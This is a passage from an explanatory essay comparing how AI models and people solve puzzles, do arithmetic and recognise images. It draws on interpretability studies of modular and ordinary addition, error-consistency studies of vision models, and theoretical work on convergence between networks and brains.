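The models solved 63–89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21–58%. Some drop is expected, because a model that independently passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five on 44% of puzzles. The comparison between models is more informative, since Gemini and Claude did about equally well on the ordinary puzzles, but Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of them and Claude on 38%. The study shows that judging these models by correct grids overstates what they can do with a rule. It doesn't show that people would do better, because no people took the five tests.

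When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. This is partly expected, since a program that is right in every case must disagree with a wrong answer. Still, it shows that most of these mistakes came from failing to apply a rule the model could state, rather than from consistently applying a different one.

Evidence about the latest models is anecdotal. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated some ARC-AGI-3 games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Most players probably don't notice a mirror image this way. In a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 identified the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Nobody appears to have classified the rules that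 Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra use, as Beger and colleagues did for o3.

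## Arithmetic: networks whose internal steps have been traced

Beger and colleagues had to infer which rule a model used on a ConceptARC puzzle from the rule it stated. For simple arithmetic, researchers can read the steps directly from the network's internal values. In a few small networks, they have written down the formula that turns the input into the answer. These networks add almost perfectly, using methods that schools don't teach.

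### Adding numbers by adding angles

In modular addition, numbers wrap round to zero at a fixed point, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right, so it had not just memorised answers.

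The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to combine them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

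For 10 and 3, cos A is 0.5, sin A is −0.87, cos B is 0 and sin B is 1. The formulas give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°.

The network then scores every possible answer c. On the clock, the score would be

score(c) = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The right answer, 1, scores 1.00, but its neighbour 2 scores 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbour would score 0.998, so a single circle barely separates them. The network therefore uses five circles with different spacings and adds up the scores. If the clock had a second circle with 150° between one hour and the next, the right answer would score 1 on both circles, totalling 2. The answer 2 would score 0.87 on one and −0.87 on the other, totalling 0, and no wrong answer would total more than 1.

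Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five contributions reduced its error measure by 70%. They also replaced the output of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas. Accuracy did not change, and the error measure rose by only 3%.

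During training, the network's scores revealed little about its mechanism. It memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the trigonometric method, but its results on training and test pairs hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and found another that also gives perfect accuracy. They trained two kinds of transformer on sums that wrap around at 59. One had ordinary attention, which sets how much each input contributes to the next step and allows the network to multiply values, as the Clock requires. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every input always contributed equally.

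The networks with fixed attention also placed the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding the angles. For 10 and 3 on a clock face, the midpoint is 15° clockwise from 12, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoints for 11 + 2, 12 + 1 and every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock lie on the same straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The method is called the Pizza algorithm because the areas around the lines look like pizza slices.

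The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. On a clock face, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 both give the centre, although the answers are 12 and 2. Numbers near each other have a midpoint near the rim, where the lines are far apart. The score for the right answer therefore shrinks with the distance between the two numbers:

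Clock score = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The extra factor is 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 12 + 1. The network compensates for small factors by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close on another.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart, divided by its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the score depends mostly on distance, as in the Pizza. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the same small change to either number's stored values has the same effect on the output. The Pizza averages the two numbers, so it treats them alike. The table gives the results for one network of each kind, including each network's accuracy when the researchers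 kept only its three main circles.

| | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers stored the numbers in clean circles, and only 6–12% of deeper ones did. The rest stored them along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has worked out their methods in the same detail. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, so some of the others may have used a slightly distorted version of the circular methods. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that only a few mechanisms can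 solve a task, since this is one of the simplest tasks researchers have studied.

### One algorithm or several

Two later papers, which share several authors, argue that the solutions are versions of one algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of identifying a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in every set. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with and without attention, and the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which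 the sums wrap round). They accept that the Clock and the Pizza may be different ways of carrying out this algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. They examined the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention, including those in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. These values would form a circle if that network had already added the angles, but they formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. Across hundreds of trained networks, neither of the earlier tests always separated the two kinds.

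But by the paper's own statistics, the two kinds still differ strongly in gradient symmetricity, and some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum of the angles. A different design, which receives the two numbers side by side, keeps them separate in its first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this design as the same algorithm because all the networks turn a pair of angles into their sum. That is a weak standard, since adding angles is what modular addition means once the numbers are on a circle. Their evidence does show that the Clock and the Pizza are much closer in their early steps than Zhong and colleagues thought.

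The tools researchers use can also make similar mechanisms look different. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly every possible frequency, unlike networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to an analysis designed for addition. When numbers wrap round at 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. Arranging the numbers by exponent shows that the multiplication network also uses a few circles and adds angles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric formulas even in an image generator trained to produce a picture of the answer.

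Neural networks of several designs therefore tend to represent the numbers in this task as points on a circle, whereas a person working out the time three hours after ten is likely to count up from ten, or to add three to get 13 and then subtract 12.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models learn ordinary, non-modular arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is somewhere in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Near the end of the computation, the model combines these results to get 95, the only number that fits both.

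This method never carries a 1, so the rough path has to be precise enough to make carrying unnecessary. If it places the answer between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would be too coarse, because 40 + 60 = 100 would leave both 95 and 105 possible.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The tracing found no such carrying step. Claude learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, whereas its way of adding developed because it produced correct answers, and nothing in training required the two to agree. The description is partly right, because one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but it is wrong about how Claude handles the tens.

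### How reliable the tracing is

To trace Claude, Lindsey and colleagues replaced its neurons with a substitute that has 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers charted which features strengthened others in producing the answer. The substitute reproduces Claude's internal values only approximately. It also takes Claude's attention as given, so the charts do not show why attention moved information from one place to another.

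The researchers check a chart by intervening in Claude itself. Their clearest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The chart showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Texas is a real step in Claude's processing, because a model that had memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not have switched to the capital of California.

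Other checks provide weaker evidence. When the researchers alter a feature, they hold the earlier layers at the altered values, so effects within those layers agree with the chart automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in Claude's final output. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the charts capture a small fraction of what the model does, so a traced path is good evidence that the path exists but weak evidence that the model uses no others.

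Anthropic studied its own model, which outside researchers cannot examine in the same way, so independent studies of open models are a useful check on its finding of two paths for addition. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar division, in which some layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

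### Many small rules or one helix

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in four open language models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They judged a component important if this changed the answer's probability a lot. On problems Llama3-8B answered correctly, the important components accounted for 96% of its performance when the researchers fixed all the others at their average values.

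Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the arithmetic, and each tended to follow a simple rule. One neuron responded when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. Several rules together can identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one rule raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule.

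They then switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. A moderate fall is what one would expect if several rules support each answer. Switching off the neurons for all the rules relevant to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

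*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the same kind of computation very differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models represent numbers along a helix. One coordinate rises steadily with the number, while the others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They propose that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the Clock algorithm. Removing the helix damaged addition about as much as removing all the information at that point in the network. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may use additional methods.

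Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their accounts don't differ simply because the models do. They may describe different levels of the same process. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 6 has a response that repeats every 10 numbers, so it can get its signal from one of the helix's circles, and a neuron that responds to a range of sizes can use the steadily rising coordinate. Nikankin and colleagues say that periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism. They also take the models' mistakes as a sign that no real algorithm is at work, but this is less convincing because an imprecise version of the Clock would make mistakes too. It is still unclear whether the neurons together carry out an angle sum or just accumulate overlapping hints about the answer.

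*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) builds on the heuristics account. It summarises findings that switching off heuristic neurons ruins arithmetic while leaving many other abilities comparatively intact. It also examines whether the same neurons handle a sum written in symbols, words or computer code.

### Mental addition in people

Adults mostly know small sums such as 6 + 9 by heart. They still take longer on 8 + 7 than on 2 + 3, partly because they have practised larger sums less and partly because they sometimes work them out, for example by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. Many people add two-digit numbers by adding the units, carrying where necessary, and adding the tens, and they are slower and make more errors when a sum needs a carry. Other methods for 36 + 59 include adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1, and adding 50 and then 9. The same person may use different methods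 on different problems, so a network that uses several at once is like people in having more than one method.

People also use rough size and last digits, which help them catch wrong answers. When psychologists show adults a completed sum and ask whether it is right, adults reject a wrong answer faster if it is far too big or too small. They also tend to reject it faster if it is odd when it should be even. Claude's two paths use much the same information to produce the answer itself, without a carrying step.

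The two also differ in what they recall. A person who knows that 6 + 9 = 15 can use the whole fact, including the 1 to carry. Claude's last-digit path keeps only the 5, and the tens come from the estimate. The way models read numbers may also make them less likely to use the carrying method. Nikankin and colleagues point out that human methods need separate digits, whereas the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single unit. Models that read one digit at a time might add differently.

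Response times, psychologists' main tool, do not help compare people with language models. A model that answers immediately passes every sum through the same number of layers, so 36 + 59 takes it no longer than 2 + 3. Psychologists also use timing to check people's accounts of how they added two numbers, which can be wrong. Someone who claims to carry should be slower on sums that need a carry. Only the internal tracing could show that Claude's account was wrong, because the carrying method and the two paths both give 95.

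## Whether more accurate vision models become more like people

Nobody has traced a large image classifier's steps from picture to label, as researchers did for networks that do modular addition. But many such classifiers exist, from AlexNet in 2012 to models that beat people on some tests, so researchers can check whether the more accurate ones are also more like people. The argument from equal success implies that they should be. If only a few mechanisms do well on a task, weak networks can differ from people in many ways, but the strongest should use mechanisms close to people's.

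*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that networks are becoming more like brains, possibly because both face similar tasks and data. Evolution shaped human vision to pick out, detect and classify things, and engineers train networks to do the same.

The evidence suggests that more accurate vision models become more like people only in some ways. The best networks now recognize distorted pictures as well as people do, but their mistakes have become only a little more human-like. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones are less like people in which parts of a picture they rely on.

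### Error consistency

Two systems that are usually right will agree on most pictures whatever their mechanisms, so raw agreement says little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which measures agreement beyond what the two accuracies would produce by chance. Two systems agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

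expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each system is right on 90 of 100 pictures. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 84 pictures, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. They then share two of their ten mistakes, while independent systems would share one on average. Sharing five would give an error consistency of about 0.44, and sharing all ten would give 1.

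Geirhos and colleagues hold that two systems with the same strategy must make similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove they share a strategy. Even two people score well below 1, because people make careless mistakes and differ from one another, so a model's score should be compared with the score between people.

High accuracy limits the score too. A network that makes no mistakes has an error consistency of 0 with everyone, because it has no errors to share. Compared with a person who gets 72% of pictures right, a network at 85% can reach at most 0.62 and a network at 90% at most 0.44, even if it fails only on pictures that the person also gets wrong. Once networks are well above human accuracy, a falling score may therefore be due only to their accuracy.

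### Results from 2020 and 2021

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with people. The table shows average error consistency on the cue-conflict pictures, such as the cat with elephant skin. CORnet-S, the network built to resemble the primate visual system, then had the best score on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks match the brain activity and behaviour of primates.

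| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but their mistakes hardly overlapped with people's. AlexNet, by far the oldest, matched people's mistakes slightly better than CORnet-S did.

More accurate networks were no closer to people on the cue-conflict pictures or on line drawings. They were closer on silhouettes, where ImageNet accuracy explained about 25% of the variation in error consistency. On ordinary photographs they were further from people, and accuracy explained about 21% of the variation, but only two people had judged those photographs.

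A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, blur and noise. The people made 85,120 judgments in total. The best models now matched or beat people on most of the sets, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures was more accurate than people on average across all of them. However, people saw each picture for only 200 ms, so the study compared the models with people's accuracy after a quick glance, not after careful inspection.

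The amount of training data mattered most. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on between 14 million and 940 million pictures did better on the altered pictures than a small vision transformer trained on one million. More data also made the models' errors more like people's on some sets of altered pictures, but a substantial gap remained. Training without labels gave much the same results as training with them when the training pictures were cropped and recoloured in the same way for both.

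Adversarial training made networks more like people in one way and less like them in another. Networks trained more strongly to resist small deliberate changes to images had a higher shape bias but handled random distortions worse. Rotating images by 90 degrees halved the accuracy of these networks.

### Error patterns in recent models

Averages over mild and severe distortions can hide the point at which models stop resembling people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used the 2021 human data for 14 types of distortion and graded each version of a distortion by how hard people found it. They converted each accuracy a into ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), subtracted the average for undistorted pictures, and divided by the standard deviation for those pictures. The undistorted average was 2.14, or an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion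 that lowered people's accuracy to 70% would score (0.85 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28 = −4.6.

Xu and colleagues used these scores to sort the pictures into four groups, from nearly normal to unrecognisable. They left out the unrecognisable group because people were guessing on those pictures, so there was no human strategy to compare against.

One study compared 31 models with people. Vision transformers were typically more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their errors were less like people's on moderately distorted pictures. On severely distorted pictures, vision transformers' errors were more like people's, and the error consistency of convolutional networks with people fell almost to zero for blur and noise. Models trained on pictures and text were the most human-like at both levels of distortion. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other,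 although that baseline is imprecise because only four people judged each distortion.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether a person and a model chose the same wrong label when both got a picture wrong. For moderate distortions, several models agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. Blur can make one animal look like another, and this evidently misleads both people and networks.

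The newest models have moved closer to people on at least one test. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, 23 of them commercial, on four tasks that involve grouping or completing what one sees. In one task, the models named 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 texture study, which ten people had judged. The table shows selected results. Its last column is from a second task, picking which of three pictured objects was least like the others, and shows how often each model chose the object that most people chose.

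| System | Silhouettes named correctly | Error consistency with people | Odd one out, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 | 86.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 | 42.6% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 | 45.6% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69.6% | 0.292 | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 41.2% |

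Thirty-four of the 45 models named more silhouettes correctly than the people did, but only four of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5, reached the human level of error consistency. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level. Models above human accuracy can hit the limit described earlier, but the most accurate model here reached only 85%, so the limit probably explains little of the gap.

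The paper's title overstates the result. Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, so more accurate models tended to be somewhat more human-like. This did not hold for every new version. Opus 4.7, for example, was more accurate than Opus 4.6 but much less consistent with people. With only 80 pictures, a difference between two particular models could be partly due to chance.

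Human-like behaviour on one task also did not carry over to others. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but its odd-one-out choices scored barely above the 39% a model would get by always naming the same position. GPT-5 Nano had the reverse pattern. In a third task, the models counted groups of coloured dots in a chart. People can usually tell only about 6 to 12 colours apart, and no family of models showed a matching limit.

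A large gap remains between people and networks when the task requires piecing an outline together. In the conference abstract *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on naming everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels, from 12 options. They broke the objects' outlines into separate line segments or dots. People first saw a highly fragmented version, then more complete ones until they could identify the object.

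People and networks all recognised the full-colour pictures perfectly. On the fragments, people's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the degree of fragmentation, while most networks stayed only slightly above chance (about 8%) and all were far below people. Seeing the same object several times may have helped people, but some networks struggled even with complete outlines. Herzog and colleagues found that the little contour integration the networks showed seemed unrelated to how well they recognised objects in general, so the more accurate networks were not more like people at piecing together outlines.

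### Where models look

A network could make human-like mistakes while relying on different parts of the picture than people do. In 2022, Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks trained on ImageNet with human data on which parts of a photograph matter most for recognising the object. Some of the data came from an online game in which players marked the most informative parts. The more accurate a network was, the less closely the parts it relied on matched the human data.

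The growing mismatch with human vision seems to be a by-product of how engineers were improving the networks, not an unavoidable result of higher accuracy. When Fel and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for relying on different parts of an image than people do, the networks became both more human-like and more accurate. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) also argues that the mismatch calls for different data and learning methods.

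This evidence is limited because the networks' side of the comparison comes from maps of how strongly each pixel affects the answer. For the X-ray networks, maps of this type gave only suggestive evidence of which cues the networks were using. Also, networks trained only on ImageNet may not represent recent, larger models, which learn from far more varied pictures.

### Predicting activity in the brain

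To test whether a network resembles a brain, neuroscientists show the same pictures to both. They fit a weighted sum of the network's internal values to the responses at each recorded site in the brain, then check how well it predicts responses to new pictures. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at naming objects also better predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey visual system. Early layers of a network tend to match early stages of the visual system, and later layers tend to match later stages. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) describes this correspondence as holding for other senses too.

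More accurate networks did not keep getting better at predicting brain activity. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021), Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared networks of several designs and found that, after training and fitting, all of them predicted activity in human visual areas equally well. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues reported that as networks had become more accurate on ImageNet, they had become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Both results would make sense if learning to recognise objects at all makes a network more like the brain, but the last gains in accuracy come from cues that the brain does not use.

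*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) also starts from the finding that networks with better recognition do not reliably predict brain activity better. It attributes the match between networks and human vision to texture. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) show how such a claim can be tested. They recorded the brain waves of 57 people who viewed photographs, versions reduced to their texture, and versions with the background removed, each for 100 ms.

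They then worked out how different the brain's responses were for every pair of pictures, did the same for five networks, and used the networks' differences to predict the brain's. When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' responses to those photographs predicted brain activity only marginally better than their responses to the texture versions. The networks' success at predicting brain activity therefore depended little on recognisable objects. The experiment does not show that the brain ignores form, because brain waves recorded at the scalp are a coarse signal and people only glanced at the pictures and did not have to identify anything.

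Brain recordings support the same conclusion. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that brain regions specialised for categories such as faces did not distinguish photographs of objects from scrambled pictures with the same features, and neither did networks trained on ImageNet. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* (2024) reports a similar bias towards texture in macaque neurons.

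People, however, can easily tell an object from a scrambled version of it. So either other regions supply information about how the parts are arranged, or later stages extract it from signals these measurements miss. A network can match this stage of the brain closely and still behave unlike a person, which helps explain why CORnet-S did very well on Brain-Score but very badly on error consistency.

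Matching the brain's response to texture may not mean perceiving texture as people do, either. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main network designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with human perception of textures. Vision transformers may come closer, though neuroscientists have usually preferred convolutional networks.

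Some of the apparent likeness also comes from lenient measures. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) analysed scans of four people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. The human visual system has three main pathways, one mostly for recognising objects, one for guiding actions, and one for perceiving movement and social scenes. By standard measures, networks trained to classify objects were highly similar to all three, even though the pathways do very different things.

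Marvi and colleagues trace this to the weighted sums. If researchers can combine a network's units in any proportion, the network can fit well even when its units respond to quite different things from the brain's. They instead broke down each set of responses into 20 components, such as one for faces and one for food, and tested whether pictures that activate the same component in the brain also activate the same component in the network. By this measure, networks clearly resembled the pathway for recognising objects and were much less like the other two. That is good evidence of some convergence on the task the networks were trained for, but the study did not test whether more accurate networks converge further.

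### Judgments of similarity

The odd-one-out task can show how people and networks organise objects that both name correctly, because it tests which objects each treats as similar. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with people on three sets of similarity judgments. A network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and training goal had a much larger effect. Bigger networks are usually more accurate, so greater accuracy does not automatically bring a closer match to people on this measure either.

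*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), the odd-one-out study that the Max Planck Society describes, explains part of the remaining gap. Across 1,854 objects, people's choices depended mostly on meaning, such as whether an object has to do with animals or fire, while the networks' choices depended more often on appearance, such as being round or white. The researchers call this a visual bias. It may partly reflect a difference in knowledge, since a person who sees a guitar has probably heard one, while an image classifier has only seen pictures.

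Training on text may supply some of this missing knowledge. In Athreya and Malladi's tests, the image networks trained with captions had the highest odd-one-out scores among the image networks, and ten of the 23 commercial models scored higher still. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched people's most common choice only 56% of the time, whereas that choice stayed the same 86% of the time when researchers asked people about the same objects again.

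Researchers can also train networks directly on human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that a simple linear adjustment of a network's internal values, fitted to one collection of similarity judgments, substantially improved its match with people on two others. People's concepts range from fine distinctions, such as between two breeds of dog, to broad ones, such as between animals and tools, and networks do not capture all of these levels. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the same group extended the approach by training a model to imitate human judgments and then using it to adjust several large vision models. The adjusted models better matched people's judgments and uncertainty on a wide range of similarity tasks. They also did better on several standard machine-learning tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

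This is the strongest sign that human-like organisation and good performance can go together, as they did in Fel and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, though, the networks became more human-like first and performed better afterwards, so neither shows that ordinary improvements in accuracy make networks see more like people. A match on similarity judgments is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when a network has learned from such judgments, as Centaur's success at predicting people's choices was for the same reason. The evidence would be stronger if the adjusted models also recognised fragmented outlines, or failed on the silhouettes that people fail on, since nobody trained them to do either.

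## When equal performance is evidence of a shared solution

Matching people's score is good evidence that a network shares their mechanism only if networks that work differently would seldom match it. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that a network solves a task as people do at 20%, and expects such a network to match people's score 95% of the time. If the test is so easy that 90% of networks with other mechanisms would also match it, a match raises the researcher's estimate from 20% to only about 21%. If only 10% would, a match raises it to about 70%. The dispute about convergence is largely about how often networks with different mechanisms would perform equally well.

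### The contravariance principle

In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which states that the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can do it and the more alike those mechanisms are. Almost any network can learn to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, using any difference between them, but far fewer can sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins use the principle to explain why networks that can do the harder task resemble the brain's visual system.

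Cao and Yamins count one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. The harder task therefore can't have more solutions, but its solutions need not resemble each other. For example, infinitely many numbers satisfy x² ≤ 9 and only two satisfy x² = 9, but 3 and −3 are as far apart as any two numbers in the larger set. So a demanding task could leave one cluster of similar mechanisms or several distant ones, and researchers have to check which for each task.

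Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the principle for networks that repeatedly take weighted sums and then apply a simple nonlinear function to each sum. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if weighted sums of one network's values reproduce the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match one to one, apart from their scale. Weak alignment at two neighbouring layers forces units to match, provided that the task depends on their nonlinearity. The reason is easiest to see with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum and leave positive sums unchanged. Each unit's response has a kink at zero, and weighted sums cannot remove a kink or move it, so the two networks' kinks must line up. The theorem gives a minimum:

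share of units that match ≥ m ÷ d

Here d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number with which any such network can reach the required performance. If a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 768 units, at least 78% of them must match.

Their other main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, the alignment spreads backwards layer by layer, except in a vanishingly small set of networks. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They also name two unchecked assumptions: that the systems contain no redundant units, and that training does not steer networks towards the exceptional cases.

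The theorem assumes that the two systems' final values correspond on every input in the task, which is a bigger obstacle for the argument from equal success. This condition is much stronger than equal accuracy. People and image classifiers with similar accuracy often fail on different pictures, so they do not meet it. The theorem therefore supports using agreement on individual items as evidence of a shared mechanism, but gives little support to using accuracy.

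The principle also has some experimental support. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 paper in which Huang and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which feed their values back into themselves over time. On harder tasks, networks that started from different random values developed more similar internal dynamics, even though their weights differed more. The two methods that networks find for modular addition also fit the principle, since that task is very easy.

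### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues extended the idea from one task to many. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks trained on different data, even when one learns from pictures and another from text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world behind the data. Their argument relies partly on the contravariance principle, since a network that must perform many tasks has fewer representations (the internal values it produces for an input) to choose from. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that training favours simple solutions.

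Huh and colleagues measured convergence by comparing neighbours. For each picture, they listed the pictures with the closest values in each of two networks and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had neighbours more like one another's, while the weak ones varied. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbouring captions matched the vision models' neighbouring pictures.

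The agreement between pictures and text reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or between one and two shared neighbours in lists of ten. That is still well above the score of about 0.01 expected from two unrelated networks on a set of 1,024 items (10 ÷ 1,023).

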